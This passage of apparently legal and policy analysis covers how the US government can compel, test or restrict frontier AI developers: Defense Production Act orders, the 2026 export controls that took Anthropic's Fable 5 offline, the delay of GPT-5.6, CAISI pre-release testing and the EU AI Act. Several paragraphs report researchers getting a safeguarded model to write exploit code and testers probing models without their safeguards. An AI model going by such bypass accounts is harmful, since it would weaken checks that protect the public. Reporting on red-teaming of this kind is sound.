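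The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities, for example by reserving part of a data centre for military work. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says the President must find under Title I that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The text of the Defense Production Act applies these findings to controls on a material's general distribution to civilians, so they would matter more to an order rationing AI chips than to a single order for Claude.

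The government still pays for what it orders, and the supplier cannot charge it more than it charges for comparable orders or impose different terms. A rated order is therefore much like an ordinary purchase, except that the supplier did not agree to it. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter Anthropic, but its executives would have to take the threat of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

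Section 707 protects a company from damages for anything it does to comply, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Anthropic had diverted computing power from a bank to the Pentagon under such an order, the bank could not have recovered its losses from Anthropic. But the section does not require the government to cover a company's costs. During the Vietnam War, the government used the Act to obtain the herbicide Agent Orange, made to its specifications. Veterans sued the manufacturers, which settled for $180 million. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two of them, because it read section 707 only as immunity from liability. A developer forced to supply a model for weapons would want the contract to require the government to cover such costs.

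Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government fund production rather than order it. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries. Later that month, Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reported that President Trump had formally declared energy shortfalls a risk to national defence. The Act is clearly in use, but payments to refineries that want to expand are poor evidence of what the government can force an unwilling company to do.

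### An expiry date of 11 December

As of early December 2026 the Act is in force, but most of it expires on 11 December. Congress has always given it an end date. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress extended the Act to 30 September 2026, so it was in force when Hegseth made his threat. The latest extension is part of the stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) changes the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December and leaves the President's powers as they were.

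During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an unrated one, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, though they can arguably keep placing orders under existing rated contracts. The government therefore could not use a rating for the first time against a reluctant developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few provisions that never expire, which include the protection from liability.

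A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until 2031 and let the President use priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate companion in August. The limit is weaker than it looks, because a President can declare a national emergency alone and dozens are already in effect. The limit would still have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, since he would have had to connect a disagreement over contract terms to an emergency.

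### Three demands on Anthropic

The threat to compel Anthropic could have meant ordering it to deliver the Claude it already sold, to deliver it without contractual restrictions, or to build a different Claude.

The government's case is strongest for the existing product, and it would probably win. The Act covers services and technical information as well as goods, and Anthropic could plainly supply a model it had been supplying since 2024. A lawyer for the company could argue that the Act exists to move military orders to the front of a queue, and that there is no queue for copies of software. The text gives this argument some support, because it presents the power to make a company accept an order as a means of "assuring such priority". But computing capacity and engineers' time are scarce even if copies aren't, and a judge would hesitate to second-guess the Pentagon during a war. Winning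 would gain the government little, because Anthropic was offering to keep supplying Claude with two restrictions. The order would mainly have guarded against the company ending supply altogether.

The restrictions themselves are a closer question. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic's two restrictions had been in its military terms from the beginning, so they look regularly established. The company was also not singling out the government, since its commercial customers had to accept more restrictions.

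The government could reply that "terms of sale" means matters such as price and delivery, not what a customer may do with a product after buying it. It could also invoke the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary. On that reading, the government's conditions override the supplier's usage policy. The wording is broad, but Congress wrote it with steel and rubber in mind, and the Supreme Court has lately wanted clearer language before letting the executive use an old statute for something new and important. Anthropic seems to have the stronger argument under the current rules, but Commerce could change those rules, and the outcome would then depend on the statute.

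An order of this kind would have required almost no work from Anthropic. The department already had the model, and only a contract limited its use. It needed the Act either to use the model beyond those limits without breaching the contract or to get later versions on the same terms.

Retraining is the hardest demand to justify. Some of Claude's refusals come from its training and would remain even if every contractual limit were removed. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and Anthropic did not supply a Claude trained for autonomous warfare. The government could answer that the Act's definition of services includes "development" and that manufacturers regularly build to military specifications. It could also cite General Motors, which Trump ordered in March 2020 to make ventilators, a product it had never sold. That case shows that the Act can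 cover a product new to the company, but General Motors was already working on ventilators with a specialist firm before the order, so it does not show that the Act can force an unwilling company to invent one.

An order to remove a filter is easier to defend than an order to retrain a model, because the product already exists and the supplier only has to switch something off. OpenAI is therefore more exposed than Anthropic was, since it might be able to disable one of its cloud safeguards in an afternoon.

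Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw a contradiction in the two threats. Using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, yet within days Hegseth designated it a threat. The government could reply that a supplier the military cannot do without is dangerous because it might withhold its product. That reply fits the fear that Anthropic would refuse a mission, but not the later claim that the company might poison its models, since a department that believed this would be unlikely to order more of them.

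### The 2023 reporting order

The government had already used the Act to obtain information from AI developers. Title VII lets the President demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use the Act to make companies report on their most powerful models. The order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

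The duty applied to developers whether or not they agreed to it. xAI had not signed the White House commitments that July, but if it trained a model above the threshold, it would have owed the same report as OpenAI, which had signed. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Act to compel reports from developers, and in September Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule.

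Critics called the order an attempt to regulate civilian software under a law about military supply. Its defenders replied that a model able to help design a biological weapon obviously bears on national defence. The order is evidence that companies will comply with a demand for information, but because no developer challenged it in court, it is weaker evidence that the demand was lawful. The order was also modest, since it required companies to hand over their safety results but did not let the government delay a release if it found the results unsatisfactory.

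Even so, the information power is probably the Act's most useful tool against a developer that declines a testing agreement. It lets the government demand a report rather than a new product, and courts have long given agencies wide latitude to ask for records. Trump revoked Biden's order but did not change the statute. As long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, a President dissatisfied with voluntary disclosure can issue a similar order without new legislation.

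### Seizing a company or its model

Compelling a company to fill an order leaves its owners in charge. Taking over the company requires much clearer authority. The Act originally provided some in Title II, which let the government requisition property. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, his lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The Supreme Court ruled against him, and Congress let Title II expire the following year.

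A President who seized an AI developer today would start from a weaker position than Truman, who could have tried to follow a requisition statute that Congress let lapse in 1953. Under Justice Jackson's concurrence in the steel case, which courts now treat as the main test, presidential power is at its lowest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. Letting a power lapse is not the same as forbidding it, but a court could reasonably see the lapse as evidence of what Congress wanted.

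One narrow seizure power survives in the 1948 law on military conscription. It lets the President take over a company's plant if the company refuses an order for articles Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. An AI model doesn't fit that category well. Even Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security users, was offered to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

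If the government found the authority, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets count as property, so a developer could claim compensation for its weights as well as its buildings. The amount would depend on what the government did with the weights. If it kept a copy on a classified network, Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else and would lose little more than the price of a licence. If the weights leaked, Anthropic could lose much of its value. In either case the developer would normally have to sue for money afterwards, because courts rarely block a taking when compensation is available. The clause may offer nothing to others who lose money because of the taking. In 1923 the Supreme Court denied compensation to a business that lost a valuable steel contract when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's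 entire output.

### Compelled speech and the engineers

A developer ordered to retrain its model could also object that the government was making it speak. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when a court ordered it to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and argued that forcing them to write code violated the First Amendment. The FBI then found another way into the phone, so the court never ruled on Apple's objection.

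Anthropic's version of the argument would be somewhat stronger than Apple's, because choosing how a model responds to moral questions resembles writing more than disabling a passcode limit does. Anthropic also told the court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites that conflicted with her beliefs. The government would rely on a 2006 case in which the Court let Congress pressure law schools to admit military recruiters. The Court reasoned that hosting recruiters was conduct and that nobody would mistake their views for the school's. A classified model would have no public audience, which helps the government. The argument would be of little use to a developer that objects only to losing a contractual limit, because an order removing that limit would not change the model's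 output.

The company's engineers may be a larger obstacle than constitutional limits. Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the government can order a company to do the work but cannot order its staff to stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board reversed itself within days. A forced retraining could provoke something similar at Anthropic, where many people joined because of the company's position on safety. Employees who stayed could do the job slowly or badly, and the department would have trouble telling whether they were holding back or the problem was hard. The department would also be trusting a model whose makers had opposed it, a situation it later said it feared.

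### Nationalisation

The government could avoid bargaining with a developer by owning all of it. Lichtenberg reported that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told other technology executives in June 2026 that the political momentum favoured nationalisation. Two months later, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government should "catch the companies as they fall" if investors gave up on them. Schneier and Sanders thought the two developers might never make a lasting profit, because models are costly to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly behind.

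Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The research side would resemble a national laboratory under congressional oversight, while the data centres would operate like public utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. They pointed to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. In their view, public ownership would make the models more transparent, keep advertisers out and end the wasteful race to train ever larger ones. They would give executives and investors no golden parachute and bring researchers' pay into line with civil service pay.

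Governments have rescued failing companies this way before. In 2009 the US Treasury took about 61% of General Motors during its bankruptcy, when the old shares were almost worthless. It put in about $50 billion and eventually lost about $11 billion. Buying a successful developer would cost far more. At OpenAI's reported November valuation of $1.25 trillion, fair compensation would exceed a sixth of annual federal spending. Markets have not so far produced the collapse the plan needs, and in June Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter.

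The plan's financial argument is also a reason to oppose it. If a model loses its value in months and others give away something nearly as good, taxpayers would have to keep paying for replacements. OpenAI's projected 2026 loss of $14 billion equals 7% of federal research and development spending, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. Congress could afford that, but every year it would have to choose to fund AI models over research in medicine and physics.

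Supporters of nationalisation also have to trust whoever runs the government. Schneier and Sanders want models that reflect democratic values, but a President who appointed the managers would strongly influence which values those were. David Sacks's warning about a fusion of corporate and government power applies more strongly to nationalisation than to a 5% stake. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, public ownership would have removed the company's power to refuse surveillance work without giving Congress any new reason to restrict that work. Legislators could write restrictions into the law creating the new agency, and the case for public ownership depends heavily on whether they would.

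Schneier and Sanders accept that employees who dislike government pay can go elsewhere. Most existing national laboratories avoid that problem by having universities or companies run them, so their scientists are not civil servants and can earn more. A nationalised OpenAI might need the same arrangement to keep its researchers. Without it, the government could get the weights and the data centres but lose the people who knew how to build the next model to a private rival, which would be as free to turn the government down as OpenAI had been.

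## Export controls and pre-release testing

The Commerce Department can restrict who uses an AI model without buying the model or owning its developer. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that foreigners could not use its two newest models unless the department granted a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at officials' request.

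### How the controls work

The department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most American goods, software and technology with civilian uses. They also cover some foreign products made with American tools or designs. In these rules, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

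Most exports do not need a licence. Whether one does depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS keeps a control list that describes sensitive items by their technical features and sets out which destinations require a licence. A company can therefore ship an advanced AI chip to Germany without a licence, but needs one to send the same chip to China. BIS also publishes the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans need a licence to supply, often even with ordinary goods. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, compared with one year and $10,000 under the Defense Production Act.

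Adding an item to the control list usually means publishing a rule. BIS can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader restriction. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

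An export can also happen inside the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign, but an engineer on a temporary work visa does, so an AI company may need licences to share controlled technology with its own staff.

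### Chips, weights and remote access

| Part of an AI business | Treatment under the export rules |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | On the control list since October 2022, with licences required for China and some other countries |
| Weights a developer keeps private | A January 2025 rule covered the most powerful models, but Commerce announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it |
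| Weights anyone can download | Outside the regulations once published |
| Use of a model or rented chips over the internet | Traditionally not an export, but the June 2026 letter treated use of Anthropic's models as one |

Weights fit export control law fairly well, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called them the cleanest fit. But Anthropic's customers never receive Claude's weights. They send questions to Anthropic's servers over the internet and get answers back. A control on weights alone would have stopped Anthropic's foreign researchers, possibly including people it needed to fix the problem, from working on the model, but would not have affected any customers.

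In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user gets no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under the export rules. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that BIS lacked the power to control remote access. Legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt, but the bill and the three opinions together are good evidence for Mayer Brown's reading.

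The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. A Chinese laboratory could obtain some of Fable's abilities by asking it millions of questions, without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answered by comparing Fable to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source from object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's reply one.

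Rozenshtein raised another theory, that some answers are controlled technology. Working instructions for attacking a power grid, for example, might count as information necessary to use controlled cyberattack software. This theory is more convincing than the one about access, but it would justify controlling only those answers, not help with a foreign student's essay. To ban all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate controlled answers from the rest.

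### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, American and British government testers helped look for ways around Fable's safeguards.

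Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported that its researchers had found one. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. An unnamed White House official called the controls "a last resort" and told Politico that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

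The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any foreign national, including those it employed. In the copy Reuters (2026) saw, Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models.

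Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence user. The second provision covers only specified countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown called that reach unprecedented, though it accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. A letter limited to China and Russia would have been much easier to defend in court, but it might have done less for security, since a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore.

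Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration of the exploit, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, the order did not keep this ability from Chinese intelligence, which could get it from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but outsiders can check the claim for the named models, which are already on the market. The government published no assessment of its own. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that CAISI, the department's testing centre, assesses the models. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an order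 that took both models off the market.

Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and public access to Fable returned the next day.

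In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on how it would release Mythos, Fable and future models, according to the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick wrote that he could bring the controls back if the company failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. He could therefore respond to a broken promise with another letter, so the government did not need a contract that would let it sue for damages.

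No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that the department had exceeded its powers, but dropped the case once access returned. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the statute that companies usually use to challenge agencies, so a future challenger would probably have to make the same argument or rely on the Constitution.

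### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received no such letter, but two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

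OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. It planned to start with 20 partners, and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that, according to OpenAI executives, the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. The executives could not share how officials made their choices.

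CAISI tested the model while OpenAI engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced the public release of GPT-5.6, which followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Fable had been offline for almost three weeks, and Anthropic had to take it away from people already using it, which probably harmed the company's reputation more than a late launch would have.

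### The June framework and the CAISI agreements

Officials handled both cases without a settled procedure. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June asking for one within 60 days. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the National Security Agency to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to review such a model before they release it to "other trusted partners", so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review.

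Officials showed the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August. It covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the review, developers must limit their own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

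The White House did not publish the framework. Companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph it, so they relied largely on memory, Axios reported in September. Companies without an invitation knew even less, and Semafor found concern in the industry that they might not take part because they did not know what they would be joining. But officials may not mind losing companies with less advanced systems, since they expected to leave many of those out anyway.

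CAISI's testing agreements are older and broader. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had one by May 2026, but Meta did not. The agreements provide for joint research and pre-release testing, and allow CAISI to reassess models after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Officials probably learn most from testing versions without safeguards, which shows what an attacker could do after bypassing the filters or stealing the weights.

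NIST announced no penalty for declining an agreement or leaving one. A developer that does either can still sell its models, and CAISI can still test them once they are on the market. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, although DeepSeek had not signed an agreement. A developer that refuses keeps officials from seeing its model before release or without its safeguards. It also loses the evaluators' findings and its best chance to explain a worrying result before White House officials hear about it from a competitor.

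### Whether testing was still voluntary

After GPT-5.6 got what a source called a green light, a White House official denied that the government had given one. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), citing the June order's language on licensing. The order is narrower than that answer suggests. Its testing section does not authorise a mandatory licence, but another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the export power that Lutnick used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The order also gives companies no enforceable rights, so OpenAI could not have sued to insist that testing was optional.

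Other officials were more direct. Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick called Altman to warn against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next leading laboratory come forward. Kessler replied with a regulatory threat that he had the power to carry out, saying companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the June order.

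Testing was legally voluntary for developers with leading closed models, but refusing it was risky. Companies with weaker models had something closer to a real choice, because officials had shown little interest in those models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That is a fair description of OpenAI's experience in June, but a licensing law would give applicants published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

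The threat makes joining more worthwhile only to the extent that joining reduces a developer's risk. Anthropic had been testing its models with the government for nearly two years when it received the letter. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, complained that the government had reviewed and cleared Fable before disabling it. In the earlier example, tests cost the developer 100, publicity is worth 20 and a sanction costs 200. If the developer faces a 0.5 chance of an order when it refuses and none when it cooperates, joining is worth 20 + 0.5 × 200 = 120, which is more than the tests cost. If cooperating only lowers the chance to 0.3, joining is worth 20 + 0.2 × 200 = 60, and the developer should decline.

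Officials would answer that Anthropic got into trouble for refusing their later request, not for taking part in the tests. The order gives developers who believe this a strong reason to do what the White House asks, but those who think the administration was punishing an old enemy will learn little from it about their own risk. Defense Secretary Hegseth encouraged the belief that it was punishment by celebrating the order and calling it proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence for the officials' explanation, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and officials still restricted its model.

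Both companies wanted firmer rules. OpenAI told the government that customer-by-customer approval was not its preferred long-term model. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use its existing powers to publish a temporary entry on the control list describing the abilities that concerned the agency, so that every developer could test its model against the same threshold. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, also objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on model releases, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

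### Nvidia's payments for licences

Anthropic regained its foreign customers by making promises about safety. A year earlier, Nvidia had agreed to pay for access to foreign customers.

Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 for China, with performance low enough to stay within the export rules. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, and the company wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly on stock it could no longer sell. That August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and the government then issued the licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. AMD accepted the same terms as Nvidia for its MI308 chip.

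The Export Control Reform Act says that BIS may not charge a fee in connection with a licence application. The Constitution also provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously held that, under this clause, exporters did not have to pay a federal harbour charge of 0.125% of their cargo's value, because a charge based on value did not match the harbour services they used. A payment of 15% of revenue is even less related to the cost of processing a licence.

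The government could reply that Nvidia agreed to pay, whereas a tax is compulsory. But the ban on fees would mean very little if officials could withhold a licence until the applicant offered to pay. The government's better constitutional argument is that a Taiwanese company makes Nvidia's chips, and a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China is arguably not exported from any state. That argument does not help with the statute.

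The deal also undermined the security case for the controls. If the H20 would help the Chinese military, a payment to the Treasury does not reduce that help, and if it would not, the government had no security reason to withhold the licence. Supporters could say that the H20 was a close call, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That argument supports granting the licence but does not explain the 15% payment.

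Nobody tested these arguments in court. Nvidia and AMD would rather pay than lose the Chinese market, and few others could show that the payments harmed them. Weeks after the deal, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation to collect the money. Chinese officials discouraged local companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the government's share would have been at most $7.5 million.

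In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The administration took more care over the legal form this time. In January 2026 Commerce published a rule allowing it to consider such sales case by case and requiring the chips to be tested in the United States. Trump then put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country, exempting those meant for American use. Because chips bound for China have to enter the country for testing, the government collects its 25% on an import, which the Constitution allows it to tax. This is much easier to defend than a private promise to share revenue, though a critic could still call it an export tax in disguise.

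An AI developer could face a similar bargain. Once officials require a licence for foreigners to use a model, they can ask for safety tests, a share of revenue or company stock in return for granting it. Safety tests would be the easiest to defend, because they concern the risk that is supposed to justify the control.

### Developers that export controls barely reach

The order worked on Anthropic because the company had foreign customers and foreign engineers and could not check users' nationality. Other developers differ on each of these points.

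A letter like the one Anthropic received would affect even an American developer that sold only to 200 hospitals in the United States, since some of its engineers and many of the hospitals' doctors and nurses would probably be foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If the developer already had such a system, it could exclude the foreign users and continue to serve everyone else, so an export order would hurt it much less than it hurt Anthropic. If all its engineers and users were citizens or permanent residents, the order would have almost no effect, even if the model was dangerous to Americans.

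A foreign developer such as France's Mistral depends on American chips even if it sells nothing in the United States. BIS can require a licence for chips made in Taiwan, because American companies design them and the factories use American equipment. It could in principle refuse Mistral new chips until the company accepted testing. The pressure would build slowly, since Mistral could keep using the chips it had. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a type that BIS restricted for China in October 2023, more than a year before the model came out. A developer can also rent chips in a third country, where the uncertainty over remote access helps it. Threatening a French company would also cause political trouble. The European Commission had already warned during the Anthropic episode that American controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security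 News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026).

The threat to withhold American chips means less to a developer that uses Huawei's. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a Pangu model on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. In May of that year, BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate American law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. A Chinese developer with no American business can ignore that warning, although a bank with a New York branch would take it seriously. The United States can still restrict the memory and manufacturing equipment that Huawei needs to make more chips. Those restrictions slow the whole Chinese industry over several years, but they give officials nothing to offer an individual developer in exchange for a safety test.

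Officials could put such a developer on the Entity List. Commerce added Z.ai in January 2025, but the company has continued to release models. The Trump administration also considered listing other Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But the Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, not whether they can download its models. BIS added no one to the list between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008.

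Export controls are hardest to apply to an open-weight developer once its model is public. The regulations do not cover published software, and BIS could not retrieve the copies anyway. Harvard Law Review suggested that Anthropic might have claimed the same exception for Fable, but the argument would have been weaker because the public could use the model without receiving the software. Before publication, officials could try sending a letter. They would have to explain why posting weights online differs from publishing any other software, and they might face a free-speech claim. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for a mathematician who wanted to post encryption code, but the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

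The August framework excludes open models and expressly does not restrict them after release. A developer can therefore avoid the 30-day review by publishing its weights, but it then cannot withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous flaw. Few companies would give away their best product just to avoid a month's delay, but the exclusion gives a developer that is already undecided one more reason to publish. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that administration officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models. Even then it would remain voluntary, and a Chinese laboratory would have little reason to submit a model to the National Security Agency.

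## Regulation that binds developers whether or not they sign

A Chinese laboratory can ignore the White House's testing framework, but if it offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, it must obey the AI Act. Signing the Act's voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, has the same duties. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws that also apply without a developer's consent, and Congress is considering one.

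### What the AI Act requires

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks and form part of other companies' products. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, generally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It must also tell companies that build on the model what they need to know about its abilities and limits. A developer that publishes its model's weights under an open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation requirements, but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

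The Act places further duties on providers of the most powerful models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the dangers it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Xinhua lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks the provider must address. Providers that publish a model's weights are not exempt from these duties.

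A threshold based on computing can miss a capable model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter (a weight the model uses at a given step) and each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, so training took roughly

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, but it must decide model by model.

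### Signing the code, refusing it and signing part of it

The code appeared in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission has said that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code, and that it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they comply with the law. The Commission suggested that these companies compare their measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warned that they could expect more requests for information.

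Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the company's refusal that month, saying the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". If the code does go beyond the Act, that is a sensible reason not to sign, because a company that refuses only has to meet the Act's requirements. For example, signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each systemic-risk model by the time they release it, whereas the Act mostly requires companies to provide such information only when officials ask for it. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because Meta now has to guess which alternatives the AI Office will accept instead of following the code's list of measures.

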